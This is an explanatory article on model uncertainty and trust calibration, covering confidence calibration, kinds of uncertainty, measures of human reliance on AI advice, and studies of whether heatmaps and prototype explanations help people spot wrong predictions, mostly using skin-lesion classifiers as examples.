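# Using Visual Explanations to Judge When a Model Is Uncertain: Trust Calibration and the Usability of Explanation Tools

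## What is model uncertainty, and how can it be shown?

Model uncertainty is how unsure a machine-learning model is about a particular prediction, as estimated by some method. Software that displays a model's predictions can also show this uncertainty as a number, a colour or a chart. It can also add a visual explanation, which is a picture meant to show why the model gave its output. Designers hope that these displays will help people trust a model, and rely on its advice, as much as its reliability warrants.

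A classifier might take a close-up photograph of a skin lesion and choose among three diagnoses: melanoma, an ordinary mole, or a benign keratosis (a harmless scaly growth). For one patient, it outputs "melanoma, 87%". The doctor deciding on a biopsy needs more information than this number provides. When the classifier gives 87%, is it right about 87 times in 100? Did its training images include lesions like this one? Is the prediction based on the lesion, or on the ruler beside it? If the figure had been 55%, what about the photograph would have made it so low?

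### From raw scores to calibrated confidence

The 87% comes out of a short calculation. A neural network classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function converts these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the raw score of class k. With raw scores of 4 for melanoma, 2 for a mole and 0 for a keratosis, the exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, and their shares of the total are about 87%, 12% and 1.6%. The software shows the largest share as its confidence score, its estimate of how likely its prediction is to be right. The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that a prediction with a score of 87% has an 87% chance of being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that training can make the score too high, because a network that already classifies almost all its training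 images correctly can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident about them.

Confidence is calibrated when it matches results. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should turn out right. A single prediction cannot pass or fail this test, since the lesion either is a melanoma or is not, so calibration is a property of a collection of predictions. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts n test predictions into groups B₁, B₂ and so on by their confidence, finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right predictions, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

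ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through nine predictions by a classifier of cats, dogs and toads. They fall into three groups.

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Share right | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.545 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 3 | 0.750 | 0.6875 | 0.0625 |
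| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.867 | 0.200 |

The error is (2 × 0.045 + 4 × 0.0625 + 3 × 0.200) / 9, or about 0.104, so confidence differs from the success rate by about ten percentage points on average. The classifier is overconfident in the top group and slightly underconfident in the middle one, but the error doesn't show this because it uses absolute values. The error also depends on how the predictions are grouped. With ranges half as wide, it rises to about 0.18 for the same nine predictions.

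A classifier can have a low calibration error and still be useless. If 70% of lesions are benign, a program that returned "benign, 70%" for every photograph would have a calibration error of zero and would miss every cancer. To know which predictions to doubt, a user also needs correct predictions to have higher confidence than wrong ones. Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*, measured this for a plain classifier and five uncertainty methods on 5,920 skin-lesion images. When separating malignant from non-malignant lesions, a randomly chosen correct prediction had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 84% to 89% of the time, depending on the method.

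Developers can often repair calibration after training. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by one constant T, which the developer chooses using images held back from training. With T = 2.5, the scores of 4, 2 and 0 become 1.6, 0.8 and 0, and the confidence in melanoma drops from 87% to 61% while the diagnosis stays the same. This value of T is realistic, since *Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification with Swin Transformer and Clinical Metadata Fusion* (2026) describes a classifier with a calibration error of 5.2% for which the best T was almost exactly 2.5. Temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3% in one of the networks that Guo and colleagues tested, a 110-layer model that sorts photographs into 100 classes.

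The overconfidence reported in 2017 does not hold for every newer model. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found some network families that were both accurate and well calibrated, and Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that newer image models tend to be underconfident on ordinary web photographs. Temperature scaling also corrects underconfidence when the images resemble the training data, but on heavily corrupted photographs it left one recent model worse calibrated than before. On corrupted skin images, the older pattern returned and calibration error rose along with the rate of wrong predictions. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 classifiers and tested them on real changes of scanner, population and place. Combining several models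 that each started from a large pretrained one gave the best calibration. Methods that improved calibration on the changed data often worsened it on the original data. A hospital that buys a lesion classifier therefore has little reason to trust its percentages until someone has checked them on the hospital's own photographs.

General-purpose AI models can also state a confidence score when the prompt asks for one. Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, had three low- to mid-priced models diagnose 78 cases from patients' own photographs and rate their confidence from one to five. The ratings were too high relative to the models' agreement with dermatologists, and they barely tracked how difficult a case was. The sample is small and leaves out the most expensive models, but the results are a reason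 not to assume that a stated rating is a calibrated probability, even though the two can look alike on a screen.

### Noise in the data and gaps in the model's knowledge

A model can give two lesions the same low confidence for unrelated reasons. Researchers commonly separate aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard introduction.

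An early melanoma and a harmless mole can look almost identical in a photograph. The resulting uncertainty is called aleatoric, and more photographs of the same kind would not remove it. Koole and colleagues kept 3,289 such images out of training because their sources had recorded the diagnosis as indeterminate. All five uncertainty methods gave these images higher uncertainty on average than the ordinary test images.

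A model should show epistemic uncertainty about a disease that was missing from its training data. In *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022) ran a public competition in which teams trained algorithms on eight kinds of lesion. The test set also contained other diagnoses, which the algorithms were supposed to flag as unknown. The algorithms flagged 6% of these images, compared with 26% for expert dermatologists, and the 25 best algorithms classified 47.1% of them as malignant. New training images of these diagnoses could help, since the knowledge the algorithms lack already exists.

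The border between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what one is allowed to change. A coin toss counts as chance until someone knows the coin's exact physical state, an example from *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025). Similarly, a biopsy can settle a case that no photograph could. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) asks researchers who call uncertainty reducible to name the resource that would reduce it (more data, more features, or a different class of models). *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) would replace both terms, and *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some epistemic uncertainty remains no matter how much more data one collects of the kind the model meets in use. The rough distinction still helps a person using the model decide what to do, such as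 ordering another kind of test when a lesion is ambiguous or consulting someone who has seen the disease when it is unfamiliar.

### How methods estimate uncertainty

Software estimates uncertainty from a model's output probabilities, from disagreement among several models, or from an input's distance to the training data. Using the output probabilities takes the least computation. They give a confidence score and the entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. To measure disagreement, developers train several networks separately (a deep ensemble) or run one network several times while randomly switching off some of its units (Monte Carlo dropout). Distance-based methods compare the network's internal representation of an image with a typical representation for each class, and treat the image as uncertain if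 it is far from all of them.

Software can split uncertainty into two parts by comparing the predictions of several networks. The total uncertainty is the entropy of their average prediction. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual networks, and the epistemic part is the remainder. Suppose that two networks each give a lesion a 50% chance of being malignant. Their average is 50%, which has an entropy of one bit, and the whole bit counts as aleatoric because each prediction is uncertain by itself. If one network instead gives 100% and the other 0%, the average and its entropy are the same, but the whole bit counts as epistemic because it comes entirely from their disagreement. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers use the two terms, points out that under a rival definition, which counts how many plausible models are left, the disagreeing pair would have close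 to zero epistemic uncertainty.

*MelanomaNet* (2025) describes a skin-lesion system that computes both parts from ten runs with dropout, so that clinicians can tell a limitation of the model from an ambiguous case. The system flags a prediction for review when the total uncertainty passes a threshold. It is doubtful how far clinicians should rely on this split. When Koole and colleagues compared methods on the same images and with the same underlying network design, the epistemic share of the total was 39% with Monte Carlo dropout, 16% with a deep ensemble and almost zero with two other methods. The methods agreed much better about which lesions were uncertain, with rank correlations between 0.54 and 0.91. When the 20% of lesions with the most uncertain predictions were set aside, the deep ensemble's error rate on the rest fell from 7.4% to 2.5%. No clinician reviewed the lesions set aside,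 so it is unknown whether doctors would have found them difficult too.

### Why a model can be confidently wrong

A neural network can become extremely confident about inputs that are far from its training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for ReLU networks, a very common type. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the raw scores change linearly. An input that keeps moving in one direction eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there the gap between the highest raw score and the others keeps growing, and softmax turns this growing gap into a confidence approaching 100%. Temperature scaling cannot fix this, because dividing an unbounded gap by a constant leaves it unbounded. In contrast, networks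 whose scores fade with distance from the training examples give every class about the same probability when the input is far away.

The proof does not strictly cover photographs, since pixel values have limits. But the same paper also reports that a network trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence of 82% when shown letters. The competition entries that classified unknown skin diseases as malignant made a similar mistake, in a task where errors can affect patients.

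A model can also misclassify a familiar-looking image. In Koole and colleagues' comparison, a lesion's measured uncertainty rose as more methods misclassified it, but dropped again on the images that nearly all the methods got wrong. Overconfidence was highest on those images. A clinic that sends only the uncertain cases to a doctor would miss these errors. Combining methods offers little protection because they rank the images so similarly.

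### Three questions a display can answer

Why a model gave an output, how sure it is, and why it is unsure are different questions, and a display that answers one may not answer the other two.

Visual explanations mostly address the first. A heatmap, also called a saliency map, colours the parts of an input by their influence on the prediction, so the border of a lesion might be red and the surrounding skin blue. A display of similar examples places the photograph beside training images that the model treats as similar, with their diagnoses. An altered input is a version of the photograph changed so that the model's output would be different, such as the same lesion with a more even outline, which the classifier would label a mole.

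The simplest way to show uncertainty is a confidence number or a bar of matching length. A chart can instead show a range, such as five networks' estimates of the chance of melanoma, running from 60% to 95%. Some systems list all the diagnoses that remain plausible. *Uncertainty-Aware and Explainable Ensemble Deep Learning Framework for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Classification* (Islam and Ferdouse, 2026) describes a system that calculates a heatmap and an uncertainty estimate separately, so a heatmap centred neatly on the lesion can appear alongside either high or low uncertainty.

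An uncertainty explanation addresses the third question by showing which features of the input contribute to the model's uncertainty. It would have helped in a case that Koole and colleagues found. Images from one hospital had the highest average uncertainty of any source, and they had white backgrounds where the other sources used black. When the researchers painted the background black on 16 of these images, average uncertainty fell for all five methods. A doctor who saw only "55%" might attribute the doubt to the lesion, when part of it came from the background. Another of their findings calls for an answer to the first question. Almost all the non-malignant lesions with very low uncertainty had a clinician's measuring marker in the picture, which the model seemed to associate with harmless lesions. The researchers did not measure this effect, but if it is real, a heatmap might reveal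 it, while a confidence bar would only make the prediction look safer.

Uncertainty explanations use the same formats as ordinary explanations, so the two are easy to confuse. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, compute a heatmap for each of several predictions by the same model, then colour each pixel by how much these heatmaps vary. The result is printed beside an ordinary heatmap with the same red and blue scale, but its red marks the pixels that contribute most to the uncertainty. Altered inputs can also be used to explain either a prediction or its uncertainty. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, search for the smallest realistic change to an input that would make the model certain, and highlight what changed. They propose showing users this picture instead of an ordinary explanation whenever the model is unsure,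 because an uncertain prediction may depend heavily on accidents of training, such as the network's random starting values. An ordinary explanation would present the effects of those accidents to the user as if they were reasons for the prediction.

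## When does trust match reliability, and how is that measured?

A confidence bar or a heatmap is useful if it helps a person accept the model's right answers and reject its wrong ones. Engineers faced the same problem with autopilots and factory controllers long before lesion classifiers existed, and research on AI advice still borrows much of its vocabulary from that work.

### Too much trust and too little

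*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of misuse, in which people rely on automation that does not merit it. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the plane. When the navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake, disuse, when they rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits. In studies of AI advice, these mistakes are usually called over-reliance and under-reliance.

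More trust would have helped in the paper mills but not on the Royal Majesty, so Lee and See tell designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". This matters for visual explanations because pictures can raise trust whether or not the system deserves it. In one study they review, pilots became more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. In another, more realistic images led people to rely more on a system that pointed out targets. A crisp heatmap might have the same effect. Boley and Sun (2022), in *Trust Calibration as a Function of the Evolution of Uncertainty*, add that trust tends to be high both when there is little uncertainty and when there is plenty that the user has not noticed, so a high trust rating alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

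Lee and See judge how well trust matches capability by its calibration, resolution and specificity. Trust is calibrated when its level corresponds to what the system can do. It has good resolution when it changes as capability changes, so if a doctor trusts a classifier that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time, her trust has poor resolution. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of the system as a whole. A doctor might correctly expect a classifier to be right 85% of the time but have no idea which diagnoses are wrong. Her trust would be calibrated but useless, like the program that always answers "benign, 70%". Displays of uncertainty are mainly meant to make trust more specific.

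### Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Reliance is a behavior, and it depends on more than trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or decide that switching it on is more trouble than it is worth. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give the example of a bank client, who may distrust an adviser but still conclude that following the advice is the best option available, or trust the adviser in general but reject one recommendation.

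Questionnaires therefore predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' answers on a trust scale had a correlation of 0.425 with their tendency to follow the system's recommendations, so the scale accounted for about 18% of the variation in that tendency. Participants who trusted the system less also made more use of the evidence behind its advice. One explained that they "didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A further problem is that people with no technical training often do not separate their trust in a system from their guess at its accuracy.

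### When should a person follow the model?

If all mistakes are equally bad, it is better to follow the model when it is more likely than you to be right on this case. If some mistakes are worse than others, the comparison also has to account for how bad each one is. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, use the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella, with a loss of 100 for getting caught in the rain without one and a loss of 50 for carrying one on a dry day. Carrying the umbrella has the lower expected loss once the chance of rain passes one in three, even if dry weather is more likely. Similarly, a doctor may order a biopsy even when her own assessment and the classifier's output both indicate that a lesion is probably benign.

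How much a person can gain by judging case by case whether to follow a model depends on the kind of errors the model makes. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which have no recognisable pattern, from systematic ones. If all the errors are random, the person should always follow the model if it is better than they are on average, and never follow it if it is worse. If some are systematic, a person who recognises the pattern can do better than either policy by judging each case. A confidence display is one way to reveal the pattern.

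Suppose a user is right 75% of the time on every kind of case. The model marks half of its predictions as confident and is right on 90% of these, but only 60% of the rest.

| Policy | Confident half | Unsure half | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the model | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Never follow the model | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Follow only when the model is confident | 90% | 75% | 82.5% |

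The display adds 7.5 percentage points although the model and the user are equally accurate overall. This gain disappears if the cases that are hard for the model are also hard for the user, so that she too scores 90% on the confident half and 60% on the unsure half. Following the model only when it is confident then gives 75% overall, the same as either would score alone. The display is as informative about the model as before, but it can improve decisions only if the user is more accurate than the model on the cases where the model is unsure.

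A user can be less accurate than the model overall and still improve on its results. A user who is right 65% of the time on all cases would reach 77.5% by following the model only on the half where it is confident, which is better than the model alone. A user who is right 55% of the time should follow the model on every case, so the display makes no difference to her. Which situation a clinic is in has to be measured, and Koole and colleagues' comparison could not settle it because no doctor reviewed the uncertain lesions.

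The rule also requires the user to compare the model's chance of being right with her own. Even calibrated confidence gives her only the model's chance, so she has to estimate her own. If she overestimates it, she will override the model in cases where it is more likely than she is to be right.

### Measuring what people do with advice

The simplest measure of reliance is agreement, the share of final decisions that match the advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show why little can be learned from agreement alone. If a model is right on seven of ten yes-or-no decisions, a person who follows all ten recommendations scores 70%, and one who overrides all ten scores 30%. A person who follows seven could score anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which three she overrides. If she picks the three at random, her expected score is 58%, so overriding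 without being able to spot errors is worse than accepting everything.

Researchers count a model's right and wrong advice separately. Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that people accept, and under-reliance is the share of right advice that they reject. Final accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right, combines the two, but it can rise just because people follow a good model more often, even if they don't judge its advice any better. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore recommend reporting reliance and accuracy together.

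These measures leave out what the person would have decided alone. If a doctor and a classifier both call a melanoma a mole, the doctor may have given in to bad advice or made the same mistake independently. To tell these apart, Schemmer and colleagues have participants decide first, then see the advice, then decide again. They define two ratios:

Relative AI reliance = (first answer wrong, advice right, final answer right) / (first answer wrong, advice right)

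Relative self-reliance = (first answer right, advice wrong, final answer right) / (first answer right, advice wrong)

Relative AI reliance is the share of a person's initial mistakes that she corrects when the advice is right, and relative self-reliance is the share of her initial right answers that she keeps when the advice is wrong. An ideal user scores 100% on both. Both measures exclude cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, because then no one can tell whether the person relied on the model or on herself.

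A made-up example with two doctors and 20 lesions shows how much the measures can differ. Each lesion is either malignant or benign, and the model classifies 15 of them correctly.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 10 | 10 |
| wrong | right | right | 4 | 4 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 1 | 1 |
| right | wrong | right | 1 | 2 |
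| right | wrong | wrong | 0 | 2 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 4 | 1 |

The standard measures rank the doctors in opposite ways.

| Measure | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 90% | 85% |
| Over-reliance | 80% | 60% |
| Under-reliance | 7% | 7% |
| Relative AI reliance | 80% | 80% |
| Relative self-reliance | 100% | 50% |
| Final accuracy | 75% | 80% |

Doctor B looks better on over-reliance and final accuracy, but she gave up two correct diagnoses because of the model's advice. Doctor A never gave up a correct answer and only shared four of the model's mistakes. For a hospital, accuracy shows how many patients get the wrong diagnosis, while relative self-reliance is a better guide to whether the software is misleading staff. Doctor A's perfect self-reliance score rests on a single lesion, though. Small denominators are a common weakness of this ratio because it counts only cases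 where the person was right and the model was wrong.

Real experiments produce similar conflicts. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples raised relative AI reliance by 0.3% to 32.9% compared with explanations that listed important features. The examples also lowered relative self-reliance by 1.0% to 24.6% compared with no explanation. The ranges are wide and the baselines differ, but the results suggest that examples made people more willing to switch to the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how an overall score can hide this. Written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the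 effect of explanations on how often participants followed advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice. If most of the advice is right, following it more often in general raises the overall score.

### Comparison with an ideal decision maker

None of these measures shows how well anyone could have done. Guo, Wu and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision maker, who knows how often each combination of signals goes with each outcome and always picks the option with the highest expected payoff. Let R(D) be the payoff she could achieve from seeing only the person's decisions D, and R(D ∪ V) the payoff from also seeing a new signal V, such as the model's advice. The value that the signal adds is

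R(D ∪ V) − R(D)

In the worked example, let V be the advice together with its confidence mark. If the two possible answers are equally common and the user and the model make their mistakes independently, the ideal decision maker gets 75% right from the user's decisions alone and 82.5% with V, so V adds 7.5 percentage points. In the second version of the example, V adds nothing. Knowing how much V can add helps in interpreting an experiment in which a display failed to improve decisions, since the participants may have ignored useful information or had none to use. In Guo, Wu and colleagues' online experiment, people improved more over their unaided decisions when the model provided more information that their own judgments lacked.

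The method needs a known payoff and a right answer for each case. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that many decisions have neither. In their example, a hiker in fog asks a decision aid which path to take, and it correctly recommends the shorter one. The path has no trees for shelter, and when a storm breaks, she slips and injures her head. Because the advice was right and she followed it, this counts as a success on every reliance measure, although perhaps she should have chosen a path based on shelter or waited for the fog to clear. Benk and Sokol accept that matching trust to reliability makes sense for well-defined problems. Diagnosing a lesion is close to well defined, because a biopsy can usually settle the answer, but deciding how to treat a frail patient who has the lesion is much less so.

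### Three views of appropriate reliance

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance on AI advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured it and found three competing views of what it means. Ten studies took the traditional view and checked only whether people ended up accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' two-ratio approach. The other two took a "dominance" view and assessed whether the technology's influence on a person was beneficial or harmful.

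Each view names the same behaviour differently. A doctor who switches from a wrong diagnosis to the model's correct one shows "appropriate reliance" on the traditional view, "correct AI reliance" on Schemmer and colleagues' view, and "beneficial over-reliance" on the dominance view. Doctor A's four shared mistakes count as over-reliance on the traditional view, but Schemmer and colleagues' ratios exclude them. Final accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 of the 22 studies, followed by over-reliance in 13. Only eight measured under-reliance, so there is less evidence about people who reject good advice.

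Attempts to improve reliance had mixed effects. Raees and Papangelis count seven studies with positive effects, five with negative effects and six with no explicit effect. They list second opinions and cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a case before they can accept the advice, as helpful. They list explanations by example, explanations by feature and showing the model's uncertainty under "no effect". The counts are only a rough guide. The harmful factors include difficult tasks and a poor first impression of the system, which are not attempts to improve reliance, and the entry for showing uncertainty cites a single study. A display that raises relative AI reliance and lowers relative self-reliance could also count as a success or a failure depending on which ratio a study emphasises. Of the 22 studies, 20 recruited people without expertise in the task or in AI, and seven used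 a simulated AI instead of a working model.

### Why forward simulation and ratings can mislead

Many evaluations of explanations ask participants to predict what the model will do (forward simulation) or to say how much they like or trust the system, without measuring their decisions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether either approach predicts how well people make decisions with the same explanations.

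Their participants saw 24 photographs of meals, each with a question about whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time. Its explanations were either four photographs of meals it treated as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In the first experiment, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the second, 102 other people answered the question about fat themselves. Of these, 65 saw recommendations with explanations, 19 saw recommendations only, and 18 worked without the AI.

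| Result | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions of the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Trust when predicting the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trust when making decisions (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Right decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Right decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Buçinca and colleagues found no difference in performance between the two explanations in forward simulation, but when people made their own decisions, similar meals helped them catch many more of the AI's errors than ingredient lists did. These decision makers nevertheless trusted the ingredient lists more, and 63% preferred them. Neither the forward simulation scores nor the decision makers' ratings would have led a designer to choose the explanation that was better for catching errors. The main results held when the researchers repeated both experiments, though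 always with the same kind of task and with online workers.

Accuracy in the second experiment was 46% without the AI, 68% with recommendations alone and 74% with explanations. The explanations worked by the usual standard, but participants did no better than the 75% they would have scored by accepting every recommendation. They caught some of the AI's errors but also rejected enough of its correct answers to cancel the gain.

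Buçinca and colleagues attribute the mismatch to mental effort. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but when deciding about a meal they can glance at it and accept the recommendation. Participants in the first experiment found the ingredient lists more demanding, so those in the second may have skipped checking them. The experiments did not test this directly. Forward simulation is still a reasonable test of whether people understand how a model behaves, but knowing when to overrule the model is a different skill.

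How researchers observe people can also change how much effort those people make. When Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to think aloud while making the same meal decisions, eight preferred the similar meals, as in the forward simulation experiment and unlike the people who had decided in silence. Schemmer and colleagues' ratios carry a related risk because they require people to give a first answer before seeing the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people in many real jobs see the advice straight away, and that a first answer can anchor the second. In an earlier experiment by Green and Chen, which Buçinca and colleagues cite, people decided best when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the recommendation. A display tested this way may therefore look more effective than it would in a clinic where the diagnosis and the percentage appear with the photograph.

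## Can people tell from heatmaps or examples that a model is wrong?

People can sometimes tell from a heatmap that a model is wrong, mainly when the colours fall on something irrelevant, such as a ruler beside a lesion. When the colours fall on the lesion itself, a wrong diagnosis can look as convincing as a right one. Pictures of similar cases have worked better in some experiments, probably because people can use them to check the answer. Most of the evidence dates from 2020 to 2023 and comes from older image classifiers, so the exact percentages are out of date. The reasons a heatmap can mislead still apply, starting with how software draws it.

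### How a heatmap is made

Take a model that estimates the chance of melanoma from two features, the irregularity of a lesion's border and the unevenness of its colour. It multiplies each feature by a weight learned in training, and the result is that feature's contribution. The sum of the contributions, z, gives the probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

This logistic model has no constant term, so it gives a probability of exactly 50% when the contributions add up to zero. Heatmap software commonly divides all the contributions by the largest one so that every picture uses the full range of colours.

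| Lesion | Border | Colour | Sum | Probability of melanoma | Border, rescaled | Colour, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 95% | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 57% | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 3 | −2.7 | 0.3 | 57% | 1 | −0.9 |

Lesions A and B get the same heatmap, although the model is nearly certain about A and close to guessing about B. The probability depends on the size of the contributions, but rescaling keeps only their proportions.

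The model is uncertain about lesion C because strong evidence for melanoma almost cancels strong evidence against it. A heatmap that marks evidence against melanoma in blue would show this conflict, but many heatmaps leave that evidence out. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 experiments, 57% of which used Grad-CAM, a method that sets negative values to zero. A Grad-CAM heatmap of lesion C would show only a bright red border.

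An image network doesn't compute how much each part of a photograph contributed to its prediction, so software has to estimate this. Grad-CAM uses grids of numbers from one of the network's last layers, where each grid responds to some visual pattern. It measures how strongly each grid affects the raw score of the predicted class, adds up the grids weighted by that effect, removes the negative values and stretches the result over the photograph. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels. Masking methods repeatedly hide random parts of the photograph and give credit to the pixels whose presence keeps the predicted class likely.

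With a fixed colour scale, lesion B's map would look faint, which might warn the user. But a fixed scale would not be enough for a classifier with several classes, because its confidence in one class also depends on the scores of the others. If the raw score for a mole rose from 2 to 4, matching melanoma's, the lesion classifier's confidence in melanoma would drop from 87% to about 50%, but a map of the melanoma score could stay the same. To see this uncertainty, the user would need a confidence display, maps for the other likely diagnoses, or a map of the uncertainty.

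### Wrong predictions can look convincing

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies, each with 50 online workers, on what people can learn from four kinds of visual explanation. Two were heatmaps, from Grad-CAM and from BagNet, a network that scores small patches of an image separately and adds up the results. The other two used prototypes, patches of training images that the network treats as typical of a class. ProtoPNet matches prototypes with regions of the new photograph, and ProtoTree uses such matches as the steps of a decision tree. The main studies used photographs of 200 bird species. The researchers hid the species names so that participants who were not bird experts had to rely on the explanations.

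In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that it was right.

| Method | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points |

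The difference was close to zero for Grad-CAM and ProtoTree, which is what we would expect if their explanations gave people no information about correctness. Kim and colleagues attribute the high belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias. But no group saw the predictions without explanations, so the study can't separate how much the explanations persuaded people from a general tendency to say yes.

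In the distinction task, participants saw four candidate classes for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and picked the one they thought was right, so they could not say yes to everything. Guessing would score 25%. When the model's own prediction was right, participants scored 71.2% with Grad-CAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. When the model was wrong, the score fell to 26.4% with Grad-CAM and 32.0% with BagNet. The researchers did not test the prototype methods on wrong predictions.

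Participants also had to say which of the four classes the model had chosen. With Grad-CAM, they identified the model's choice for 53.6% of its wrong predictions, about twice as often as they identified the correct class. The heatmaps therefore gave them some idea of which class the model favoured, but almost no idea of whether that class was correct. A user who picks the class with the most convincing heatmap will mostly agree with the model, even when it is wrong.

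Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object to how HIVE questions people about prototypes. They argue that fine-grained ratings are unreliable when people disagree about what each option means. HIVE also sorted the prototypes by class and hid their activation values, although many prototype networks do not make decisions that way. And it used species labels to judge the prototypes, with no sign that participants knew how 200 bird species differ.

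Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations because a full ProtoPNet explanation contains ten prototypes with their source images, heatmaps, scores and weights, and people in pilot studies found ProtoTree's full decision process overwhelming. The low scores for prototypes may still partly reflect what the researchers cut. This objection applies much less to the Grad-CAM result, because participants in the distinction task chose an answer instead of rating one. Unfamiliar birds don't fully explain the poor results either, since people using Grad-CAM with photographs of everyday objects scored 51.2% when the model was right and 30.0% when it was wrong.

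The participants liked having explanations even though the pictures barely helped them find errors. To switch to a model without explanations, they wanted it to be more accurate by 6.2 percentage points in low-risk uses and 10.9 points in high-risk ones.

### Predicting what the model will do

Heatmaps might still teach people enough about how a classifier behaves to anticipate its mistakes on new images. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested this by asking 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs, a method called forward simulation. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar training images with the network's results: six correct detections, three missed animals and three false alarms. Half the participants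 also saw heatmaps for these examples, but never for the photograph they were judging. Independently of whether they saw heatmaps, half the participants saw the network's scores for the ten most likely classes.

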